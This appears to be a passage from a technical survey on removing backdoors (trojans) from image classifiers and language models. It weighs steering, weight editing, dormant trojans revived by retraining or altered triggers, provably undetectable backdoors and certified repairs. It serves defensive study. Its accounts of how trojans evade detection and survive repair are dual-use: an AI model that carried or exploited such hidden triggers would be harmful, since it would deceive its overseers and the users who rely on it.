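All six autoencoders contained an almost perfect detector, but only the residual-stream features could switch the trojan off, and the results depended on the settings. In four of the eight residual-stream runs at this layer, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation was enough to reduce the switching rate to 33% or less, so the researchers couldn't tell what the features did in those runs.

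A feature that varies with the trigger can reveal a trojan, but changing that feature switches the trojan off only if later layers depend on it. Suppose the trigger raises two numbers in the activations from 0 to 5, and later layers use only the first to decide whether to write French. Either number reveals the trigger perfectly, but setting the second to zero doesn't stop the French. Attention features may fail for a related reason, since one attention layer contributes only part of the residual stream and deleting its contribution leaves whatever earlier layers added. Khilar similarly found that the weight changes that revealed a trojan didn't cause it.

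A feature can also appear too late in the model for zeroing it to help. At the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations came from triggers. It seems to reflect the model's decision to write French, whatever the reason. The switching rate was 71% before that layer's selected features were set to zero and 77% after.

The German results also show that suppressing a behaviour is different from producing it. Removing the features stopped the switch to German completely, but amplifying them never caused it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that one direction may not be enough to start the switch because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

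A feature's ability to produce the behaviour is also weak evidence that it belongs to the trojan, since a bilingual model without a trojan may also have a feature that makes it write French. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering direction that produced four unrelated behaviours at four different strengths, so a direction that switches off a trojan at one strength may do something else at another.

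### Steering without knowing the trigger

Anthropic's probes, built from short questions, detected sleeper agents without using the trigger. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether the probes' directions could also switch off the trojans in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they don't refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. The weights of all these models differ from the originals, so a difference doesn't by itself suggest a trojan.

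Steering the model's activations along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but as Harabor and colleagues note, a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found no single steering intervention that switched off the trojan across a whole model family without breaking the model.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They built a similar probe from 50 yes-or-no questions. Amplifying it triggered the target output on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for the country trojan and both sentiment trojans, but suppressing it reduced the ASR by only 38% for the country trojan and by less than 4% for the other two. The probe may find a general direction for misbehaviour that these trojans don't depend on.

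Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had more success moving steering directions between models of the same family, with a transfer rate of 96%. But they first learned a mapping between the two models' activations, and both models had been trained on the same trojan data. Someone who has downloaded a single suspect model would have neither the mapping nor a second model trained on the same data.

*Ghost Hunt* also reports that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A defender who relied on these benchmarks could therefore think a broken model had been repaired. A multiple-choice test may need only one letter from the model, whereas in a longer answer steering acts on every token and each error becomes part of the text that the model continues.

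### Removing a known trigger's direction from the weights

A defender who knows the trigger can switch the trojan off permanently. NEEDLE, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), finds the trojan's direction from the average difference between triggered and ordinary responses, then edits the weights so that the layers can no longer write anything along that direction. It needs no clean reference model and no further training.

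Simply deleting the direction made a trojaned Qwen3 model give more harmful answers, because the direction overlapped with those that the model uses to refuse. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions. If $b$ is the trojan's direction, with length 1, and $u$ is the part of it at right angles to all four, each weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

Suppose there is one refusal direction, (1, 0), the trojan's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer outputs (3, 4). The output's component along the trojan's direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Deleting this component directly subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (0, 0), which also erases the refusal component of 3. In NEEDLE's version, $u$ is (0, 0.8), and the result is (3, −2.25). The refusal component is still 3, and the trojan's component is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 0.

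The protected edit has a length of 6.25 instead of 5, and it grows as the overlap increases. If the trojan's direction lay entirely among the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and no protected edit would exist. This could be a problem for trojans whose target is a refusal.

Kim and colleagues report that NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) of the defences they compared, with an ASR of 0% on trojans that insert code, and that it had little effect on ability or safety.

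### What each defender has to know

These methods made very different assumptions about what the defender knows.

| Method | Hidden trojan's trigger | Clean original | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Yes | No | Harmful prompts with refused and compliant answers |
| Residual-stream features in *LLM Forensics* | Yes | No | An autoencoder for the model |
| Shared features | No | Yes | An autoencoder, and triggered prompts for other trojans |
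| Probe direction in *Ghost Hunt* | No | No | Six questions |

The method that relied on the fewest assumptions did no better than chance. The first two methods removed trojans most completely, but they used the trigger itself. A defender who knows the trigger can also block it or train the model to ignore it, so steering is worth using only if it works better than those simpler measures.

The autoencoder may be the easiest requirement to drop. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering open-weight models with individual neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The trigger is harder to do without. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without it, but they still used triggered prompts to choose which features to suppress. Suppressing these features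 in a later layer reduced switching to French from 75% to 39%, and to German from 92% to 39%.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender knows what the trojan does. They searched for steering directions that produce that behaviour, then compared those directions with autoencoder features to work out the trigger. This worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings. A defender who has the clean original model can learn something without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text similar to its fine-tuning data. This works for narrow fine-tuning, but a few poisoned examples in a large, varied training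 set would probably leave a fainter trace.

*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) reports an effective defence that needs no auxiliary model or safety dataset. It compares pairs of prompts that carry the same harmless meaning in different proportions, even if both activate the trojan. This suggests that a steering direction can come from the prompts themselves, although *Ghost Hunt* shows that a generic set of questions isn't enough.

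The shared features are most useful to a developer who is about to fine-tune a clean model on untrusted data. That developer has the clean original and can get triggered prompts by planting practice trojans in copies of it. CAFT can then block the shared features during training, even if the developer doesn't know the attacker's trigger or target. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use CAFT this way, and CAFT doesn't protect against an attacker who edits the weights after training.

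## Trojans that survive removal

Suppose a defender repairs the BadNets road-sign classifier, tests it on stop signs with the yellow square, and finds an ASR of 1%. This shows that the square no longer produces the label "speed limit". It doesn't show why, because a model in any of these states could give the same result:

- The trojan is gone, and the model responds to the square much as a clean model would.
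- The trojan is dormant. Much of what the attack changed is still in the weights, and a little further training brings the behaviour back.
- The trojan responds to a changed trigger, such as a slightly altered square, that the defender didn't try.

A dormant trojan can respond to a changed trigger. Two studies from 2024 found such trojans in image classifiers that had passed the usual test.

### Bringing a dormant trojan back

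In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted four trojans in CIFAR-10 classifiers and repaired the classifiers with five methods: ANP, I-BAU, BTI-DBF, FT-SAM and FST. BTI-DBF can use the triggers it recovers for unlearning. FT-SAM is a kind of fine-tuning that favours weights tolerant of small changes, and FST resets the last layer before fine-tuning.

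They then trained each repaired model briefly on clean images mixed with a few poisoned ones, fewer than 1% of the number in the original attack. For comparison, they gave the same training to a clean model and to models that had unlearned the attacker's real trigger. The table shows the results averaged over the four attacks. PAM is the remedy Min and colleagues propose.

| Model | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after further training |
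|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Unlearning the real trigger | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Clean model, no repair | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The clean model learned almost nothing from the poisoned images, so the five ordinary repairs must have left some trace of the trojan behind. The number of poisoned images has to be chosen carefully, though, because a few more would have planted the trojan in the clean model too. The trojan also didn't always come back. On a larger network repaired with I-BAU, the ASR of a BadNets patch rose only to 17.9%.

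Anyone who can retrain a model could also plant a new trojan in it, so further training is mainly a way to measure what a repair left behind. However, a buyer could still restore the old trojan by accident by fine-tuning a repaired model on data that contains a few poisoned samples. Min and colleagues also showed that an attacker may not need to change the repaired model. Adding a small, image-specific change to triggered images raised the ASR by 66 points on average, while the same changes had little effect on clean models.

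### Moving further from the trojaned weights

To find out why unlearning the real trigger lasted, Min and colleagues mixed the trojaned weights $W_0$ with the repaired weights $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

When a model given an ordinary repair was mixed with the trojaned model by combining their weights, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the trojaned model. When the repair used the real trigger, the ASR was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the trojaned share passed 80%. The researchers conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early, at weights that give a low ASR but are still close to the trojaned model's.

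Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization or PAM, pushes the model further away. At each step, it takes the current weights $W$, moves a distance $\rho$ back towards the trojaned ones, and calculates the training gradient there:

$$\tilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}$$

It then applies that gradient to $W$. The training images contain triggers recovered by BTI-DBF and have correct labels. A nearly repaired model already classifies most of these images correctly, so training on them changes it little, but the model at $\tilde W$ still makes mistakes that training can correct.

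After further training, the average ASR of models repaired with PAM was 4.6% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell more on the harder datasets. Compared with the trojaned models, it was 1.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 points lower on Tiny ImageNet, although the paper describes the loss as around 2%.

The step size $\rho$ controls this trade-off. For a blended pattern on CIFAR-10, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after further training from 33.3% to 0.3% but lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 92.0%. The researchers used different values for different attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do this. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy stays above a fixed limit.

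PAM also depends on the quality of the recovered triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that PAM is limited against trojans whose features are entangled with normal ones, because BTI-DBF recovers those triggers poorly. They also repeated the further-training test on BTI-DBF, ANP and a newer unlearning method called SAU, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases. Their method, BI-BAU, trains on altered images that resemble the trojan's effect but keep the original content, so that the model forgets the trojan but not its normal task. They report that the ASR stays low even after attempts to reactivate the trojan.

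### Altering the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, altered the trigger without changing the repaired weights. They tested six repairs against seven attacks, using the BackdoorBench setup.

They first measured how much of each trojan remained. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" uses the neurons that the trigger affects most. For each layer $l$, let $S^{(l)}$ be the similarity between a model's activations in these neurons and the trojaned model's, measured on triggered images. The coefficient averages over $N$ layers:

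$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A clean model scores 0 and the trojaned model scores 1. If a layer's similarity is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

The coefficient was often high even when the attack success rate was close to zero. It was especially high for FST, probably because resetting the last layer disconnects the trojan's features without removing them. It was lower for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, which resemble adversarial training.

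The researchers then searched for one small change to the trigger that would work on every image. They tested an attacker who knew the repaired weights and one who could only send inputs and read the scores.

| Repair | ASR, original trigger | ASR, altered trigger, weights known | ASR, altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
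| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.3% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

These averages are for CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse's average starts so high because the repair did not change the ASR of four of the seven trojans, so those trojans never became dormant.

The comparison with clean models weakens the result considerably. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of search succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean models and 93.9% on repaired ones. With queries only, the figures were 57.0% and 59.9%. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 therefore looks like the ordinary vulnerability of classifiers to adversarial examples. On Tiny ImageNet, with the weights known, the search succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean models and 71.0% on repaired ones, which is better evidence that part of the trojan had survived.

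Adding random noise to each input could disrupt the query-only attack. But at the strongest noise Zhu, Liang and Wu tested, accuracy on trigger-free inputs was only 67% to 70%, and the altered triggers still worked 57% to 75% of the time.

Later work has found the same weakness to varying degrees. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested its own pruning method on German traffic signs and found that altered triggers had an ASR below 50% in half of the cases. SAU was slightly better at blocking the target label but hardly better at restoring the correct one.

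Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for a separate trigger for each image, guided by the direction in which the original trigger moves the model's activations. On CIFAR-10, NAD had reduced the original trigger's ASR to 7–10%, but the new triggers had an ASR of 63–85%. After BAN, the original trigger's ASR was 8–21% and the new triggers' was 74–87%. Unlearning the original trigger also often left the new ones effective.

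These results are hard to interpret without the same search on a clean model. Abad and colleagues describe testing a clean model only with the original trigger. Their search could also change each pixel by up to 12.5% of its range, and in the 2024 study clean CIFAR-10 models were already easy to fool at 5%. Searching along the trojan's direction makes it less likely that the result is an ordinary adversarial example, but a clean model may have a similar direction that leads to the same label.

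### Dormant trojans in language models

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested ways to repair LoRA adapters that made a small Qwen model output a malicious command. In each part of the adapter, their basic repair deletes the direction in which the trigger changes the output most. This lowered the attack success rate to 0%, but one training pass over five poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. With adapted versions of Fine-Pruning and ANP, the rate rebounded to between 92% and 100%.

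The original model without any adapter had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% after one pass and 100% after two. The repaired adapters had kept something of the trojan, but only the ASR after the first pass could reveal it, because after two passes the results were the same with a dormant trojan as with none.

Fu and Gao found that the rebound depended on how much of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output remained. With 58% remaining, one pass restored the trojan completely. With 23% remaining, the attack success rate rose to 42%, and with 12% remaining, it stayed at zero. These percentages come from only 12 test prompts.

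Deleting six of the adapter's eight directions at once also prevented the rebound after one pass, but not after two. Filling the gaps with directions from a harmless adapter lowered the ASR after the second pass to 43% on a larger set of 50 prompts. An adapter that had never contained a trojan reached 42% in the same test, so the added directions seem to make new poisoning harder rather than remove more of the old trojan. In the 12-prompt test, a third pass brought the ASR to 100% for both.

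Even the basic repair can damage an adapter's intended behavior. When Fu and Gao applied it to a harmless adapter trained to give short replies, the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters. With another adapter, the share of answers in the required format fell from 100% to 86%.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that an image-and-text model repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained a high ASR after training on as few as 50 poisoned samples. The ASR rose much more slowly after repair with the paper's own method, which removes the trojan's directions from the weights. The comparison includes an unrepaired model but no clean one, so it doesn't show how quickly 50 samples would plant a new trojan.

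A repair can also leave bad behaviour hidden behind a trigger that nobody planted. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes for broadly misbehaving language models can hide the misbehaviour until a particular context appears. It also cites a finding that may explain why such behaviour is hard to remove. Trojans that switch a model's language rely heavily on attention heads that the model already uses for that language, so deleting the heads used for French, for example, would damage the model's normal French along with the trojan.

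### Testing a repair

A sound test must check for each of these kinds of failure and include a comparison that shows what a successful repair would look like.

| Test | What it can reveal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The original trigger, counting correct answers as well as the target | A failed repair, or a trigger that now causes a different error | A clean model |
| Altered triggers | A trojan that still responds to variations | The same search on a clean model |
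| A little further training on poisoned examples | A dormant trojan | The same training on a clean model, with the ASR measured after each pass |
| Activations and weights | Traces of the trojan that don't currently affect the output | The trojaned model and a clean one |
| Written answers and the model's intended task | Damage from the repair | The model before repair |

Counting correct answers matters because it reveals trigger shifting. Chapagain and colleagues designed TICU to prevent this shifting, but even they say that TICU doesn't guarantee deletion for every possible trigger. Multiple-choice scores can hide the damage from steering, so it's important to test written answers too. Fu and Gao also found that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts reference text, couldn't replace a direct check of the answer's format.

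No single test is enough to show that a trojan is gone. FST had the lowest ASR of the five ordinary repairs that Min and colleagues tested, yet the trojans in the models it repaired were among the easiest to restore. Internal measures can also mislead, since a remaining trace of a trojan may no longer affect the model's behavior. The strongest evidence of removal would be a repaired model that behaves like a clean one in every test.

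Most of these tests require the trigger, and several also require a clean model. Defenders with a downloaded model they suspect has a trojan usually have neither, but they can plant trojans of their own in similar models, repair those models and test the results. This shows how well the repair method works on trojans of that kind, but it doesn't show whether the method removed the trojan from the downloaded model.

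Reese and colleagues similarly conclude in TrojAI's final report that completely removing a trojan without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The programme's repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

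## Repairing a model without first detecting a trojan

A defender can run some repairs, such as fine-tuning or SEAM, on any model without knowing whether it has a trojan. If a working test exists, testing first seems more sensible, because repair usually reduces accuracy somewhat and most models are clean. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test exists for some trojans, but later work showed that a defender can sometimes repair a model anyway.

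### Trojans that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

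The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. In the black-box version of this definition, the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while in the white-box version the tester also has the weights and the training data.

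The black-box result applies to every classifier. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and most of cryptography depends on them. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the trojaned and original models disagree, so trigger inversion would fail. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, so someone who inspected the network might notice it.

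The white-box result rules out weight analysis as well, but it covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. For networks that use cosines, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For networks that use ReLU, a common activation function, it assumes that finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data is hard. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could check every training step and still miss the trojan, unless it supplied the random numbers itself or had proof that the company hadn't tampered with them.

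### What the proofs leave open

These theorems show that a trainer with enough control can build a trojan that no efficient test finds. They don't show the same for ordinary poisoning such as BadNets, where the attacker only adds mislabelled images. Goldwasser and colleagues cite spectral signatures as a reason to think that such poisoning would probably fail their definition of undetectability. TrojAI's detection scores are consistent with this, but they provide little evidence about attackers who use cryptography.

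The white-box proof also doesn't cover the models that most people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. Other researchers have used program obfuscation to extend the theory to arbitrary networks and language models, but this is still impractical.

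Newer work has moved closer to real networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to convolutional networks and transformers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks, one that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. It requires three conditions:

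- the first layer is random, stays fixed and greatly compresses the input
- the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much
- the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range

This trojan makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, so it doesn't directly let the attacker choose a label.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice-based trojan can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. The trojan is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner no advantage.

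A little fine-tuning does not always remove a trojan that a defender can't detect. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but that gradient descent never changes. A defender would probably notice that training had no effect, but would then need a different kind of repair.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

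Randomised smoothing is a repair that doesn't depend on the weights. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and averages the model's answers. If the trigger changes a loan request from \$250,000 to \$250,017, averaging the answers for requests within about \$1,000 of that amount should cancel the trigger's effect.

The 2022 paper gives a guarantee for this. Suppose the correct answers and the distribution of inputs both vary smoothly. Then for any model, however malicious, and any distance $\sigma$, the averaged model has two properties:

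- it gives nearly the same answer to any two inputs less than $\sigma$ apart
- it is about as accurate as the original, with an extra error that grows with $\sigma$

The defender needs only a constant number of queries per input. This is a certified defence, meaning that there is a proven limit on what any attacker can do within the stated conditions. Reese and colleagues argue for more defences of this kind, because attackers can often adapt to methods based on rules of thumb.

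The certificate doesn't cover changes larger than $\sigma$. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a trigger that exceeds it, such as one that changes the request by \$20,000. The defender can raise $\sigma$, but raising it too far blurs real differences between applicants.

A second weakness of averaging is that the model's answers to nearby inputs can all be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who wants a false answer for one input and corrupts the model's answers to everything around it. Averaging then returns the false answer, while the model's overall accuracy barely changes. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) also point out that smoothing relies on the model's behaviour near the input, which the attacker controls.

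### Correcting a model with its own answers

*Oblivious Defense* avoids this by querying the model far from the suspicious input. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 4, and asks the program for 3 + 4, which is 7, and 5 − 4, which is 1. The user then asks for 7 + 1 and gets 8. If errors on the three queries are independent, the result is wrong at most 39% of the time ($1-0.85^3$). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

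The same approach works for a model if the correct answers have a known structure. Suppose they follow the line $2x+1$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, and an attacker has made the model answer 50 for every $x$ near 4. Smoothing around 4 gives 50. A defender who instead queries the model at 7 and 9 gets 15 and 19, draws a line through them and finds the correct value at 4, which is 9. A query may land in the corrupted region, so the defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results.

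Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish local mitigation, which repairs one answer at a time, from global mitigation, which produces a whole clean model. A tax agency that doubts one decision by its fraud detector needs only local mitigation, which can take much less computation.

For both kinds, their definition of security requires the result to be almost the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, so the attacker's choices can't influence it much. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with clean test data. The assumption that the correct answers have the right structure is harder to check.

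### Three kinds of function

The global theorem in *Oblivious Defense* is about functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of simple terms, each the product of some inputs written as +1 or −1. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- all combinations of inputs are equally likely
- the correct labels are close to a function whose nonzero weights all have a size of at least $\tau$
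- the mean squared errors of both that function and the suspect model are at most $(\tau/6)^2$

The defender can then efficiently produce a clean model whose error is only slightly above that limit. The clean model's distribution barely depends on which suspect model the attacker supplied.

The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which terms matter. With $\tau=0.3$, the error limit is 0.0025, and an attacker who stays within it can shift each weight by at most 0.1. In the suspect model, every real term therefore still has a weight of at least 0.2 and every absent term has a weight of at most 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them. The defender then estimates the weights from clean data.

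This class includes small decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. For some of these functions, repair is faster than any known method for learning them from random examples. But the theorem requires extremely high accuracy. With two labels and $\tau=0.3$, a classifier can make at most one error in 1,600 inputs.

The local theorems cover linear functions and polynomials. For linear functions, the inputs must be spread evenly over a bounded convex region, one with no holes or dents. For all but a small fraction of inputs, the correct answers must be within $\delta/20n$ of a linear function, and the suspect model's answers must be within $\delta/20n$ of the correct ones. Then for every input, even one the attacker chose, the repaired answer is almost certainly within $\delta$ of a fixed clean function's answer. The defender needs no clean data, and the number of queries doesn't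 grow with $n$.

The factor of $n$ is a serious limitation. For an image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which has 3,072 numbers, the suspect model's answers would have to be accurate to about 0.0000016 to guarantee repaired answers within 0.1. If the noise in the labels is harmless and the defender has some clean samples, a refined method reduces the loss of precision and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

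For polynomials of degree $d$, the defender queries $d+1$ points on a line instead of two, and the loss of precision grows to roughly $(nd^2)^d$. This theorem also requires the share of badly wrong answers to be below $1/(20d)$.

Recognising road signs fits none of these classes, so the theorems don't yet give a usable repair for an image classifier. A repair method must also assume that the labels have some structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting about the same number of new examples, so the defender might as well train from scratch.

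### When a defender can win in principle

Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a trojan, a defender may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls judging the model static detection and judging an input dynamic detection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the dynamic kind as a game:

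1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function from the same class. It must differ from the clean one on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the trojaned function with the trigger, and has to say which.

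The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily. *Oblivious Defense* makes the opposite assumptions, letting the attacker choose the input but not the data distribution.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the trojan changes one answer in ten million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the trojan changes one answer in a thousand, $d\varepsilon$ is 1 and the defender may do little better than guessing.

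To win, the defender uses the suspect function to label a random sample of inputs small enough that it probably contains none of the changed answers. The defender learns a new function from these labels and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

This procedure can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that compute the same thing. Neural networks can imitate such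 circuits, so this result implies that no efficient filter can protect every possible network. It doesn't rule out a filter that works on networks produced by ordinary training.

Defence can also be much easier than learning. For a small decision tree on evenly distributed inputs, the defender only needs to check how many questions an input passes through. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million passes through 30 or more. A trojan that affects very few inputs usually needs a path that long, so the defender rejects any input that takes one.

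Similar checks on other functions may be harder to design. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a logical formula with a trojan triggered by a single input. No individual step in the formula receives an unusual combination of values, so a filter that looked for unusual activity at each step would miss the trojan.

### Comparing three policies

The theory shows that repair without detection is possible in some cases, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what repair does to clean models. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 models, 50 of them with trojans. Its detector catches 90% of the trojaned models and wrongly flags 4% of the clean ones. Its repair method removes 80% of trojans, whether or not the detector caught them. These numbers are hypothetical.

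The detector flags 45 trojaned models and 38 clean ones. Repairing the flagged models removes 36 of the 45 trojans. The other 9 remain, as do the 5 that the detector missed.

| Policy | Live trojans left | Clean models lost | Clean models altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and discard | 5 | 38 | 0 |
| Detect and repair | 14 | 0 | 38 |
| Repair everything | 10 | 0 | 950 |

To compare the policies, we assign 100 points of harm to a live trojan and 40 to the loss of a clean model. The table below shows how each policy's total harm changes with the harm done by repairing a clean model.

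| Cost per clean model repaired | Detect and discard | Detect and repair | Repair everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,020 | 1,404 | 1,095 |
| 1 | 2,020 | 1,438 | 1,950 |
| 2 | 2,020 | 1,476 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 2,020 | 2,160 | 20,000 |

Repairing every model is the best policy only if repair is almost harmless. Compared with detecting first, it removes 4 more trojans but alters 912 more clean models, so it is better only if a live trojan does more than 228 times as much harm as repairing a clean model. TrojAI's weight-pruning baseline badly damaged clean models, so it would be a very poor choice for this policy.

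The comparison also depends on how much a clean model is worth. If it is worth only 10 points, perhaps because it is a small road-sign classifier, detecting and discarding loses 880 points, the smallest loss in every row. But the table leaves out the replacement of the 45 trojaned models that this policy discards. Replacing them at 40 points each would add 1,800 points to the loss, and detecting and repairing would then lose less than detecting and discarding in every row.

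Real trojans may also be much rarer than one model in twenty. If one model in 1,000 had a trojan, a live trojan would have to be about 12,000 times as bad as repairing a clean model to justify repairing every model instead of only those a detector flags. The repair's success rate may also be too high if it counts dormant trojans as removed.

### Combining a filter with offline repair

A defender can combine methods. Reese and colleagues recommend a filter that takes little compute and rejects suspicious inputs while the model is running, followed by a slower offline repair that uses the rejected inputs. The filter can be fairly inaccurate because it only has to limit the damage until the repair is done. No user is waiting for the repair, so it can take hours.

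Some of the rejected inputs may contain the real trigger, which would make them useful for repair. Most repair methods have to guess the trigger or work without it. In Min and colleagues' tests, unlearning the real trigger was among the most lasting repairs. To use the rejected inputs this way, someone has to separate the triggered ones from the false alarms and give them correct labels.

SRI's Tele-LoRA could repair a language model offline without any triggered inputs. It is a small network that takes a model's activations on harmless sentences as input and predicts a LoRA adapter to suppress the trojan. The defender then merges the adapter into the model's weights. Tele-LoRA's developers train it on models with known trojans. The experiments that Reese and colleagues describe tested resistance to jailbreaks, so they are only indirect evidence that Tele-LoRA removes trojans.

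Two stages help most when they fail on different trojans. Suppose the organisation repairs all 1,000 models and also runs a filter that works against 90% of trojans. The repair fails on 10 of the 50 trojans, and the filter fails on 5. About one trojan gets past both stages if the failures are independent, but 5 get past both if the filter fails only on trojans that also resist repair.

Two stages are likely to miss the same attacks when they rely on the same assumption. For instance, STRIP and I-BAU rely on the trigger working on any image, so a trigger that works only on stop signs could get past both. Two filters that compare activations could both miss poisoned samples that look typical of their class.

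The stages can also fail together, because the offline repair never receives an example of a trigger that the filter misses. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend further layers of defence, including sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from and monitoring its behaviour. A check on a model's origin doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so a trigger designed to evade the filter and the repair wouldn't affect it.
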